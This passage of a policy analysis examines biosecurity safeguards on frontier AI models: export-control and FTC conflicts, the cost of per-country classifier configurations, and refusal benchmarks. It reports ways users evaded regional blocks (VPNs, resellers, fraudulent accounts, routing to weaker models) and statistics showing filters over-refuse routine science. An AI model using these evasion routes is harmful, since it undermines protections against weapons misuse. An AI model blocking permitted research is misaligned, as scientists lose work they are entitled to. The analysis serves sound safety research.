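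A developer that vetted only institutions could miss this last case. An approved American university may employ scientists from dozens of countries, and the developer or the university would have to know which scientists could see which answers. The June 2026 directive against Claude Fable 5, which arose from a cybersecurity concern, covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

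The same rules can obstruct the testing that safeguards depend on. Evaluators try to get dangerous help from a model and record its answers. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, so each prompt, answer or report they share with American colleagues could involve an export. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a first authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish evaluations in weeks. A company can delay the model's release, use only American testers, or risk civil and criminal penalties. Agencies can grant authorisations lasting several years, but these help less with a specialist needed at short notice than with a regular team.

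American testers also face uncertainty because the Commerce rules prohibit US persons anywhere in the world from knowingly assisting the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count as assistance, but without official guidance a researcher might worry that persuading a model to describe a weapon was a crime. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences.

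American law could clash with Europe's. Under the EU Code, a signatory must usually give independent evaluators access to the version of its model with the fewest safeguards. It must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Some samples from a biological evaluation might contain information that American law controls. All EU member states belong to the Australia Group, so the Commerce rules may often allow the transfer, but the military rules would probably require authorisation.

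The Code reduces the conflict by allowing national-security redactions. The developer could then comply with both sets of rules, but European regulators would lose some of the evidence they need to judge its safeguards. Changing a classifier threshold in France would not resolve this, because the conflict is over what evidence the developer can give regulators.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US government to confirm that genuine safety evaluations are lawful, speed up licences for them, and create narrow exemptions for approved organisations. The exemptions might cover only foreign testers from low-risk countries and require screening, records and audits. This would still treat people differently by nationality, but more of them could help find weaknesses before a model is released.

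### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

A developer that avoids these problems by using one strict configuration everywhere could face an objection from the US government. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. He warned that censoring Americans, or weakening the security of their data, to satisfy a foreign government could break the US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. He was also concerned that companies might apply foreign rules to Americans just to simplify compliance, even where those rules did not require it. He was therefore treating the de facto Brussels effect as a possible violation of that law.

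His examples were European and British laws on online content and British powers to obtain private data. The letter created no new rule and did not discuss biological safeguards. It is also hard to argue that a developer is obeying Europe when its model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. The AI Act does not specify which answers to block, American states require developers to manage the same risk, and most developers adopted such safeguards voluntarily before any of these laws took effect.

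The legal tests also make it difficult for the FTC to challenge biological refusals. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Preventing an outbreak is a large benefit, and few customers are substantially injured when a model won't answer a question about weapons. To prove deception, the FTC would need to show a misleading statement or omission, which would be difficult if the company openly describes its biological refusals.

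The warning applies more strongly to refusals that do little for safety. Suppose the AI Office pressed a developer to block harmless questions about toxins, and the developer also blocked them in Texas because using one setting everywhere was cheaper. An American student would lose a useful answer because of a foreign official's request, with little benefit in return. The warning would apply even more strongly if the developer had told its users that the block was its own safety decision.

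A developer can reduce this risk by recording why each worldwide refusal prevents serious harm, and by applying Europe's more doubtful requirements only in Europe. The FTC's warning is therefore a reason for companies to vary their safeguards by country for harmless and contested questions, but not to change the worldwide minimum for the most dangerous ones.

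## What a second configuration costs and what a strict one costs users

A developer that applies Europe's more doubtful requirements only in Europe has to run two safeguard configurations. They may differ only by a routing rule that gives French and American accounts different classifier thresholds, which costs almost nothing to write. Most of the expense is in testing both settings and retesting them whenever the model or the classifier changes. A developer can avoid this expense by using the strict setting everywhere, but its users then lose answers to legitimate questions.

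### Testing every version

Suppose a developer offers three models in eight languages, through its own service and three cloud companies that resell them. One configuration then has 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 versions to check, and two have 192.

A classifier that works in one version may fail in another. SecureBio did not test other languages in its benchmark, and cautions that a model with a high score could still be weaker in them. The connection between a service and its classifier can also fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers it now uses. An installation error let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it, which made it seem that one participant had defeated the whole system. A reseller's version could have such an error even if the developer's own did not.

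Automated tests can cover many versions because software can generate and grade the answers. SecureBio put each of its 542 prompts to a model ten times, for 5,420 answers. Doing this for all 96 versions would produce about 520,000 answers, and a second configuration would double that.

Human testing is harder to repeat. The 2025 exercise took more than 3,000 hours. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers of a later system spent 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. If the developer in the example repeated that effort for each of its three models, it would need 5,208 hours, which would cost about $780,000 at an invented rate of $150 an hour. A second configuration could double that cost.

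A developer that changes only the threshold can save some of this work. It can use the classifier's scores for attempts recorded under the strict setting to count how many would have passed under the looser one. But testers facing the looser setting might get further and try something else, so the developer would still need some new human testing.

Test results also go out of date. SecureBio tested four models in the spring of 2026 and again on 2 July. Between the tests, GPT‑5.5's refusal rate on prompts it should refuse fell from 67 to 52 per cent and Grok 4.20's from 80 to 68 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95 per cent. The developers may have wanted these changes, but a company with two configurations would have to check both after each change.

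Some developers already maintain different sets of safeguards for different models. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model has cybersecurity safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it is much less capable in that field than Mythos 5. Separate settings for France and the United States would double the number of sets.

Other work serves every configuration at once. In 2025 Anthropic was paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs that people had got past its safeguards, and a warning from them would be useful whatever threshold a country had. Its reward scheme for people who report weaknesses would be harder to share across configurations, because a weakness might exist only in the looser one. Each configuration also adds documentation, particularly if developers follow GovAI's advice to report results separately for each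 major deployment.

### Computing power

Running the classifiers used to add substantially to the computing needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues reported that theirs added 23.7 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cut this sharply, as their comparison of four systems shows. The figures in that comparison are relative to the computing used by the older classifiers, not by the model.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real requests refused |
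|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe needs little extra computation because it uses numbers the main model has already calculated while producing its answer. It passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier. If the older design added roughly 24 per cent to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1 per cent. This estimate is rough because the older design in the table is not identical to the 2025 system.

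A second configuration barely changes this cost, since each request goes through only one configuration. Countries that define danger differently may need separate probes as well as separate classifiers. The developer would also have to retrain the probes for every new model, because each probe reads one model's internal calculations.

Cheaper detection may hinder scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did. Their final system uses the probe to select exchanges for closer review, then combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

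### What a low refusal rate can hide

The published refusal rates look small. Sharma and colleagues measured an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on real traffic, but this was for an improved version of the classifiers. The version that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks refused far more. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000.

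However, most of that traffic has nothing to do with biology. If one request in 200 is about biology and all the refusals fall on those requests, the refusal rate for biology is 10 per cent. If they all fall on the one request in 1,000 that concerns a sensitive field such as virology, the rate in that field is 50 per cent. The traffic shares are invented, and some of the refusals would be correct, but an overall rate that a company hardly notices could still make its model useless to a virologist. To measure this effect, researchers have to ask models scientific questions.

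### Harmless questions and professional ones

*BioTIER* has the most reassuring results of these tests. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of its 144 harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3 per cent, and also refused the largest share of the prompts it should have refused, at 96.4 per cent. The strictest models' mistakes were mostly on harmless questions about risky subjects, rather than on general biology.

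These figures leave out much of the burden on professional scientists. SecureBio counts refusals of its 149 dual-use prompts as successes, so a model could get a perfect score while blocking all of them for a virologist without trusted access. The benchmark also uses single questions and records only whether the model answered, not how useful or dangerous the answer was. Several AI companies helped pay for its development, although SecureBio says funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis.

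Scores on the benchmark can depend on how the test is run. The later *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its own model, Beam, 97.2 per cent on the harmless prompts and 64.6 per cent on those it should refuse. It gives OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B 61.3 per cent on the prompts that should be refused, whereas SecureBio had found 47.1 per cent. Both groups could use the same published weights, so the gap probably comes from differences in their testing. A developer comparing two configurations should therefore test both the same way.

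### Routine research in BioSecBench-Refusal

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the companies American Wetware and LatchBio, tested tasks closer to scientists' everyday work in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks, most of which came with data files for the model to analyse. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research. One example, designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 tasks, labelled "Red-Team", were fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the data.

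For *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model open files and use tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, and the paper reports this as the general pattern for services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

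Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model started the task. GPT‑5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4 per cent. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to technical words in both kinds of task instead of analysing the biology.

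The ranking is reversed partly because the specialists left words such as "pathogen" in the routine tasks but avoided obvious warning words in the hazardous ones. The test is therefore good evidence that filters rely on wording, but it does not show that people with bad intentions usually get more help than honest scientists. The refusals of routine tasks were also not necessarily all mistakes. Wintermute and colleagues describe these tasks as a measure of strictness and accept that developers may set the limit in different places.

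The team also asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it. GPT‑5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13 per cent when they received only the request. This suggests a model that examines the data can catch some hazards that a filter misses, but the evidence is limited because the filters blocked so many requests that few reached the models.

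Refusals do more harm in work with many steps. Suppose an automated project has 20 steps and the filter has a 2 per cent chance of blocking each one. If the blocks are independent and any one of them ends the project, the project has a 33 per cent chance of failing. A related benchmark, *BioSecBench-Function*, measures this kind of loss on 111 tasks in which models work out biological functions from real data. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate on the tasks' endpoints, at 50.3 per cent. When refusals counted as failures, Grok 4.6 came first with 44.1 per cent. A scientist might therefore finish more work with Grok 4.6, which was less capable but less likely to refuse.

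### The same biology with different targets

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a request's risk affects how often models refuse it, keeping the rest of the request the same. The team, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The versions of one task might involve a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous bacterium and a toxin under special legal controls. Overall refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

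A high refusal rate did not guarantee that a model could tell risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than its predecessors, and no better at detecting dual-use requests. The results page for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* compares nine models that refused at least 95 per cent of a set of clearly dangerous prompts. The share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3 to 91 per cent.

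Which company developed a model predicted how often it refused, but the company's home country did not. This suggests that company policy matters more than national origin, although the test included only one European model. The test also did not measure whether a model answers differently depending on the user's country.

The 91 per cent figure is for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In SecureBio's test, the same model answered about 98 per cent or more of the harmless prompts. The two tests used different questions, instructions and graders, and instructions alone can have a large effect. When Weidener and colleagues changed the standing instructions on a smaller set of prompts, refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points for three models from other developers and by less than 7 points for two Anthropic models.

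Models usually answer harmless questions from the public, but they refuse to help with professional work on pathogens, toxins and proteins far more often, at rates that vary enormously with the model and the task. No single false-refusal rate can show how much strict safeguards hinder science. None of these tests measures what scientists did after a refusal, such as whether they rephrased the question, used another model or abandoned the work.

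### When a looser configuration pays

These costs can be put into a break-even rule. Suppose a developer uses its strict configuration everywhere and is considering a looser one for a large market. The looser one pays if

N × d × v > F + M

N is the number of legitimate biology requests a year in that market, d is the fall in the false-refusal rate, and v is the average value of each extra answer. F is the yearly fixed cost of the second configuration, and M is the expected yearly cost of the added misuse. Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison of profits has no term like M because they were writing about products in general.

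All the numbers in this example are invented. Users in one market make 2 million legitimate biology requests a year. The strict configuration blocks 6 per cent of them and a looser one blocks 1 per cent, so loosening provides 100,000 more answers, worth $4 million at $40 each. Testing and maintaining the looser one as a second configuration costs $2.5 million a year. It also adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an outbreak that would do $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $1 million a year. The total cost is $3.5 million, so the looser configuration has a net benefit of $500,000 a year.

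If the added chance is one in 500,000 instead, the expected cost of misuse doubles to $2 million and the looser configuration loses $500,000. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell these two cases apart. The rule is therefore better for ruling out a second configuration than for justifying one, because a developer can reject it without estimating the risk if the extra answers are worth less than the fixed cost.

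In small markets, the fixed cost can easily exceed the gain. A country with a tenth as many requests would gain $400,000 from the same change, but the fixed cost would still be close to $2.5 million. A developer following this rule might have one looser configuration for a large market or a group of countries, but not fifty. Scientists in small countries would get their group's configuration, even if their own government preferred a different one.

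A blocked user often has an alternative, so it is easy to overstate the value of an answer. When Fable 5's classifier reroutes a question to Opus 5, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. If a scientist can get an equally good answer from an open model, v is little more than the inconvenience of switching. M is also lower in that case, because an attacker could switch too.

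The result also depends on whose costs and benefits count. A company deciding alone would count its extra revenue, which may be far less than the research is worth to patients. It would also count only the part of an outbreak's damage that it expected to pay for. A $1 million fine in California is tiny compared with $1 trillion of damage, although lawsuits and a ruined reputation could cost the company much more than the fine. A government might leave out harm to people abroad. To find what is best for everyone with this rule, M has to include damage in every country an outbreak could reach.

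### The effect of a better classifier

A better classifier reduces the gain from having two configurations, because it leaves fewer false refusals to remove. If a developer cut false refusals by 85 per cent in both of the configurations above, about as much as Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology-related rerouting, the difference in false refusals between them would also fall by 85 per cent.

| | Original classifier | Better classifier |
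|---|---|---|
| False refusals, strict configuration | 6% | 0.9% |
| False refusals, looser configuration | 1% | 0.15% |
| Extra answers a year from loosening | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| Value of those answers | $4 million | $0.6 million |
| Fixed cost of the second configuration | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Left to cover added misuse | $1.5 million | Nothing: a loss of $1.9 million |

With the better classifier, the looser configuration would lose money even if it added no risk. Users of the strict configuration would get 102,000 more answers than before, slightly more than they would have gained from loosening the original. Users in other countries would benefit too. The developer would pay for retraining once instead of maintaining a second configuration.

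Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce both kinds of error. The clearest example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which became stricter in SecureBio's test without refusing noticeably more harmless prompts. LatchBio also reports that a revised Grok 4.6 had the best combined score so far on *BioSecBench-Refusal*, but this is weaker evidence because a model can raise its combined score by improving on only one half of the test.

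A very poor classifier also gives a developer little reason to vary its threshold by country. LatchBio tested six openly available classifiers on 73 tasks from its benchmark. One of them, Mistral's Shieldstral, has a threshold that the operator can set. Given a random hazardous task and a random routine one, it would rate the hazardous task as more dangerous only 41 per cent of the time, worse than chance. At its strictest useful setting, it caught 24 per cent of the hazardous tasks and blocked more than half of the routine ones. Even a country with a very cautious government would gain little from that setting. The classifiers were tested alone, and many were not built for these tasks, so the result does not carry over to a frontier developer's full system.

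Better classifiers help least with dual-use research, because whether a request should be answered depends on who is asking. Suppose vetted laboratories around the world make 200,000 dual-use requests a year, the default configuration blocks 60 per cent of them, and trusted access cuts this to 5 per cent. The laboratories would get 110,000 more answers a year, worth $4.4 million at the same $40 each. If vetting and testing cost $3 million a year, trusted access is worthwhile as long as the added misuse does less than $1.4 million of harm a year. Loosening the setting for a whole country would give its laboratories the same answers, but everyone else there would get them too.

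## Whether regional restrictions stop determined users

A developer that loosens its safeguards for one country has to keep people in other countries from using the looser setting. It does this by geofencing, which means changing or denying a service according to the country a user appears to be in. Developers also use geofencing to block access from countries where they do not offer their service. Both uses depend on knowing where a user is, which a developer cannot observe directly over the internet.

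### What a developer can observe about location

Developers infer a user's location from several kinds of record, and each leaves something unproved.

| Record | What it shows | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country of the last server the connection passed through | Where the user is |
| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued it | Where the cardholder lives, or that the cardholder is the user |
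| Phone number | The country whose phone company issued it | Where the phone is, or who is holding it |
| Identity document | The holder's name and, on a passport, nationality | Where the holder lives, or who uses the account afterwards |
| Company ownership | Who controls the business that holds the account | Where its staff and customers are |

People get around these checks through VPNs, resellers and partner platforms. A VPN shows the developer a network address in another country. A reseller sells people elsewhere the use of accounts it holds in a supported country, so the address, card and passport can all be genuine but belong to someone other than the user. Partner platforms build the developer's model into their own products. The developer sees the partner's servers, so it has to trust the partner to check its customers.

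The checks can fail on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that seven Chinese AI developers had covertly collected Claude's answers to train their own models, generally through fraudulent accounts. One of them, Moonshot AI, sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers over ten days, using a network of 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Operators linked to Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts with disguised addresses and payment details, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second set.

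A developer can check a user's records for mismatches, such as a French card used from an American address. But honest people produce the same mismatches when they travel, move abroad or use their employer's VPN. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts hide their location, and a check flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the honest ones. The check would flag 900 evaders and almost 20,000 honest users, so about 96 per cent of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

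Flagged users therefore need a further check before a ban, and identity documents are the obvious choice. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company may ask for a photo ID and a selfie when someone uses certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a spokesman said in June the requirement applied to a small group of flagged accounts and was meant to let their owners appeal instead of being suspended outright.

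A passport establishes nationality much better than location. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from users who lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports. One said he lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's regional policy did not mention nationality, and the company had not commented. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes a user with a Chinese passport who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November, while other users with Chinese passports kept theirs.

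These are users' accounts, and Anthropic may have had other grounds for the bans. If the complaints are accurate, though, a check meant to enforce a location rule excluded people who were following it. The check could also admit people the rule should exclude, such as a French citizen who lives in an unsupported country but shows an acceptable passport.

### Five research efforts that got past the regional block

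The best public evidence on biology comes from the same Anthropic report. It describes five cases in which scientists in unsupported regions used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. In all five, the scientists got past the regional block. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it found, but the effects of the safeguards inside the service varied widely from case to case.

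| Subject of the research | How the user got in | What the classifiers did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A reseller platform for life scientists | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application | The banned operator returned within days |
| Avian influenza in mammals | A disguised location | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models | Weeks of help, which Anthropic judged mainly clerical |
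| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Did not block it | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules, for painkillers and other drugs | Not stated | Blocked little | Ban for evading the regional block |
| Redesigned toxins | Not stated | Blocked little | Ban for breaking the regional rule |

The chikungunya project was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original requests. The company investigated anyway, because the work was planned for a military institute, and found that the platform served dozens of researchers. It banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed other developers and governments.

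The ban interrupted this operator only briefly, although WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* repeats the company's statement that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partner companies, and within weeks the operator was using new consumer subscriptions to develop the platform further. The virus research also continued, and Claude edited some of the written results.

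The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about study design and data analysis. Anthropic's stronger models had classifiers that blocked such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards but could not do expert-level biology. The regional block failed, but the classifiers still limited how much help the researcher got.

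In the other three cases the classifiers allowed most of the work, partly because Anthropic had aimed them at novices and known weapons. The orthopoxvirus application was about weakening a virus, and the venom and toxin projects involved new compounds and had mostly medical aims. Making the classifiers looser or stricter by region would not have helped Anthropic determine what these scientists intended, so the company turned to trusted access.

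Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The company concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade" its access controls.

All of this is one company's account of its own service. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, so outsiders cannot check its reading of the cases, and it chose notable cases rather than typical ones. It also did not show that anyone meant harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, went much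 further, calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The published evidence supports Klein's more cautious description.

The report also cannot show how often the regional block works, because it leaves out people who gave up when they found that Claude was unavailable and people who got in without Anthropic noticing. The block would be almost useless against such groups if the 35 research efforts came from 50 groups that wanted to use Claude, but it might be stopping nearly all of them if there were 5,000.

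### Protection when users can reach the weakest region

Anthropic's cases involve people it had barred from its service. Those who got in anyway faced the same classifiers as everyone else. More depends on a restriction that separates a region with strict safeguards from one with looser safeguards, because anyone who gets around it also avoids the strict classifier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and loose ones block 60 per cent. If a share *r* of the misusers in the strict region can reach the loose one, and all of them do so, the share of their region's dangerous requests that the safeguards block is

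95% × (1 − *r*) + 60% × *r*

If *r* is 80 per cent, protection in the strict region falls to 67 per cent. The table gives other values.

| Misusers who can reach the loose region | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests answered, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5 |
| 20% | 88% | 12 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 22.5 |
| 80% | 67% | 33 |
| All | 60% | 40 |

A regional restriction helps as long as some misusers cannot get around it. If a fifth of them can, the strict region keeps four-fifths of the benefit of its stricter safeguards. If four-fifths can, it keeps only a fifth of the benefit, while its scientists still face all the false refusals. To block at least 90 per cent of dangerous requests in the strict region, a developer could allow no more than about one misuser in seven to get around the restriction.

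The calculation treats all misusers as equally dangerous, so it overstates how well the regional restriction works. Suppose 20 of every 100 misusers are skilled and well funded, and would cause 90 per cent of the harm. If only they get around the restriction, it still holds back the other 80, and the safeguards block 88 per cent of requests. Weighted by harm, however, the safeguards block only 63.5 per cent, little better than using the loose safeguards everywhere.

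Evasion of a regional restriction does less damage when the developer uses the strict safeguards everywhere and the restriction only controls who has access. If 80 of every 100 misusers in an excluded country get in, and each makes one request, the classifier blocks 76 of those requests. The restriction keeps out the other 20 people, so the two measures together stop 96 misusers in 100. That is only one percentage point more than the classifier would stop alone, but people who evade the restriction still face the same classifier. Anthropic had this arrangement in the five cases, which explains how it could lose control of who was using Claude and still limit what some of them got.

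Nobody has published an estimate of *r* for biological misuse. Anthropic's cases show that some state-supported scientists can get around regional restrictions, and its evidence on the Chinese AI companies suggests that a well-funded organisation can regain access soon after a ban. A person acting alone may find it harder, though resellers offer access to anyone who pays.

### What a leaky fence still does

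Supporters of regional restrictions can accept all this and reply that restrictions do not have to stop everyone to be useful. Someone with a passing interest in a dangerous subject may not bother to find a reseller, and a developer would rarely learn that the restriction had stopped them.

Regional restrictions also slow determined users down, by an amount that depends mostly on how quickly the developer finds them again. If an operator needs three days to replace its banned accounts and the developer takes 27 days to detect the new ones, the operator loses a tenth of its time. If the developer detects them in three days, the operator loses half. Repeated interruptions might make a reseller's service too unreliable for a long research project, or expensive enough that some customers leave.

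The regional rule also gives a developer grounds for a ban. Anthropic did not have to decide whether the venom and toxin researchers were designing medicines or weapons, because they had broken the rule on location. This is useful in biology, where the evidence of purpose is often ambiguous. But the rule also applies to the civilian scientists who made up most of Anthropic's 30-day sample. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies were being expected to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A company that bans users for being in the wrong country does not have to judge each scientist, but it has already made a judgement about the country.

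Evasion is weak evidence of bad intentions for a similar reason. In an unsupported country, a researcher studying crop diseases has to hide her location to use Claude, just as someone working on a weapon does. A biologist who hid their location in a country with ordinary access would stand out more, so regional restrictions make concealment less informative in the countries that worry the developer most.

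Regional restrictions may also make users harder to monitor over time by pushing them towards resellers. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application carried tens of thousands of messages from unrelated customers within days. Reviewers of such an account would have to work out how many people were using it before they could tell what any of them was doing.

Regional restrictions probably help most against individuals with few resources. RAND (2026), announcing a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks, argues that cutting off information and materials may disrupt a lone person, while a well-funded group or state programme is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. Steph Guerra, who led the work, has said that model safeguards alone will not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme. Regional restrictions are therefore weakest against state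 programmes, even though those programmes are the strongest reason to treat countries differently.

### Other developers' models and open weights

Models differ widely in what they refuse, so a user who cannot get an answer from one developer's model can try another's. Many of the permissive models in SecureBio's test were old or small, so they may have been less useful. Even so, the operator in the chikungunya case thought other developers' more permissive models were good enough, and changed its platform to send biology questions to them.

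Blocked users might also turn to open-weight models, to which regional restrictions do not apply. After her team tested such models, Guerra judged that obtaining a highly capable one and removing its safeguards was "within reach of many capable actors". *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), by a different RAND group, reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's standards, and most met none. The risk from these models is therefore poorly understood.

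Leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data could help, because users could then extract less of it from the weights. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained this way could still answer questions about the omitted biology when given a relevant source. Its survey found no tamper-resistant safeguard that addresses this.

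People can take a blocked request to another model, which limits what safeguards can achieve whether they are uniform or vary by region. The next table adds this switching to the calculation above. It compares strict safeguards everywhere with a strict region from which 80 per cent of misusers can reach a region with loose safeguards.

| Blocked requests that another model answers | Requests that fail everywhere: strict worldwide | Requests that fail everywhere: leaky fence | Difference |
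|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 67% | 28 points |
| Half | 47.5% | 33.5% | 14 points |
| 90% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 2.8 points |

If other models answer nearly everything, choosing between one configuration and several hardly affects safety, and a developer has less reason to impose strict safeguards on honest scientists. The table exaggerates this effect because it counts a weaker model's answer as equal to a frontier model's. The avian influenza researcher got answers for weeks, but from models that Anthropic thought provided little scientific help.

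An alternative model matters more if it can do the dangerous part of the work. Guerra said in August that most dangerous biological thresholds had not yet been crossed, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). If a hosted model crosses one first, its developer's safeguards will matter most in the period before an open model catches up. SecureBio's estimate of a four-month lead suggests this period could be short.

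Some developers already judge new models against available open ones. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, tested whether an early version helped novices plan a biological attack more than Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that the trial had only 20 participants, involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result. Such a comparison is suitable for deciding on a single release, but small increases can add up over several. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 5 per cent relative to the previous model, the total increase would be 63 per cent, and 20-person trials could easily miss every increase.

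Honest users also switch models when safeguards block their work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a cyberattack on its own servers in 2026. Safeguards on Claude models wrongly classified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, have urged governments not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need them. A virologist blocked by a strict regional setting might switch to an open-weight model for an equally good reason.

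When people leave a hosted model, its developer can no longer see what they are doing. Anthropic discovered the five research efforts only because the work passed through its own service. RAND's strategy relies on detection as well as restriction, and would have companies and governments share warning signs that look harmless separately. RAND also finds that several of these measures become less effective if the United States acts alone. Strict regional restrictions on one company's models could therefore reduce the help that a dangerous user gets but also remove a chance to find them.

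Users who get around a regional restriction can also use the restricted model to improve its alternatives. Anthropic says Moonshot saved some of Claude's answers to train its own models, and Moonshot releases its leading Kimi model with open weights. In Anthropic's research, a model trained on a frontier model's answers could gain dangerous biological capabilities even when those answers contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and its report does not include enough detail for others to check the finding. If the finding is correct, evasion for purposes unrelated to biology could still make open models more useful to someone who wants a biological weapon.

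## What developers have chosen

Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to serve some countries, though determined users can get past such restrictions. In the countries they serve, they describe their ordinary biological safeguards by model, not by country. A user's country has mattered more for trusted access. Nationality also mattered in June 2026, when a US order about foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers.

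### Countries without service

According to OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend accounts used outside the places it lists. The list leaves out Belarus, China and Cuba but includes Afghanistan, Burundi, the Central African Republic and Chad. The governments of the last four have little money for inspecting laboratories or screening DNA orders, so OpenAI probably did not design the list to withhold its models where other defences against biological attack are weakest. Sanctions and foreign relations explain it better, and China's own rules for chatbots may also be a factor.

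Anthropic has explained its restrictions more fully. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran among the countries whose companies could not use Anthropic's commercial services. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments can force firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and raises the concern that such firms could use Claude's answers to train competing models. It mentions military uses but not biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum counts regional blocking as a biological safeguard, but Anthropic seems to have tightened its block mainly for other reasons.

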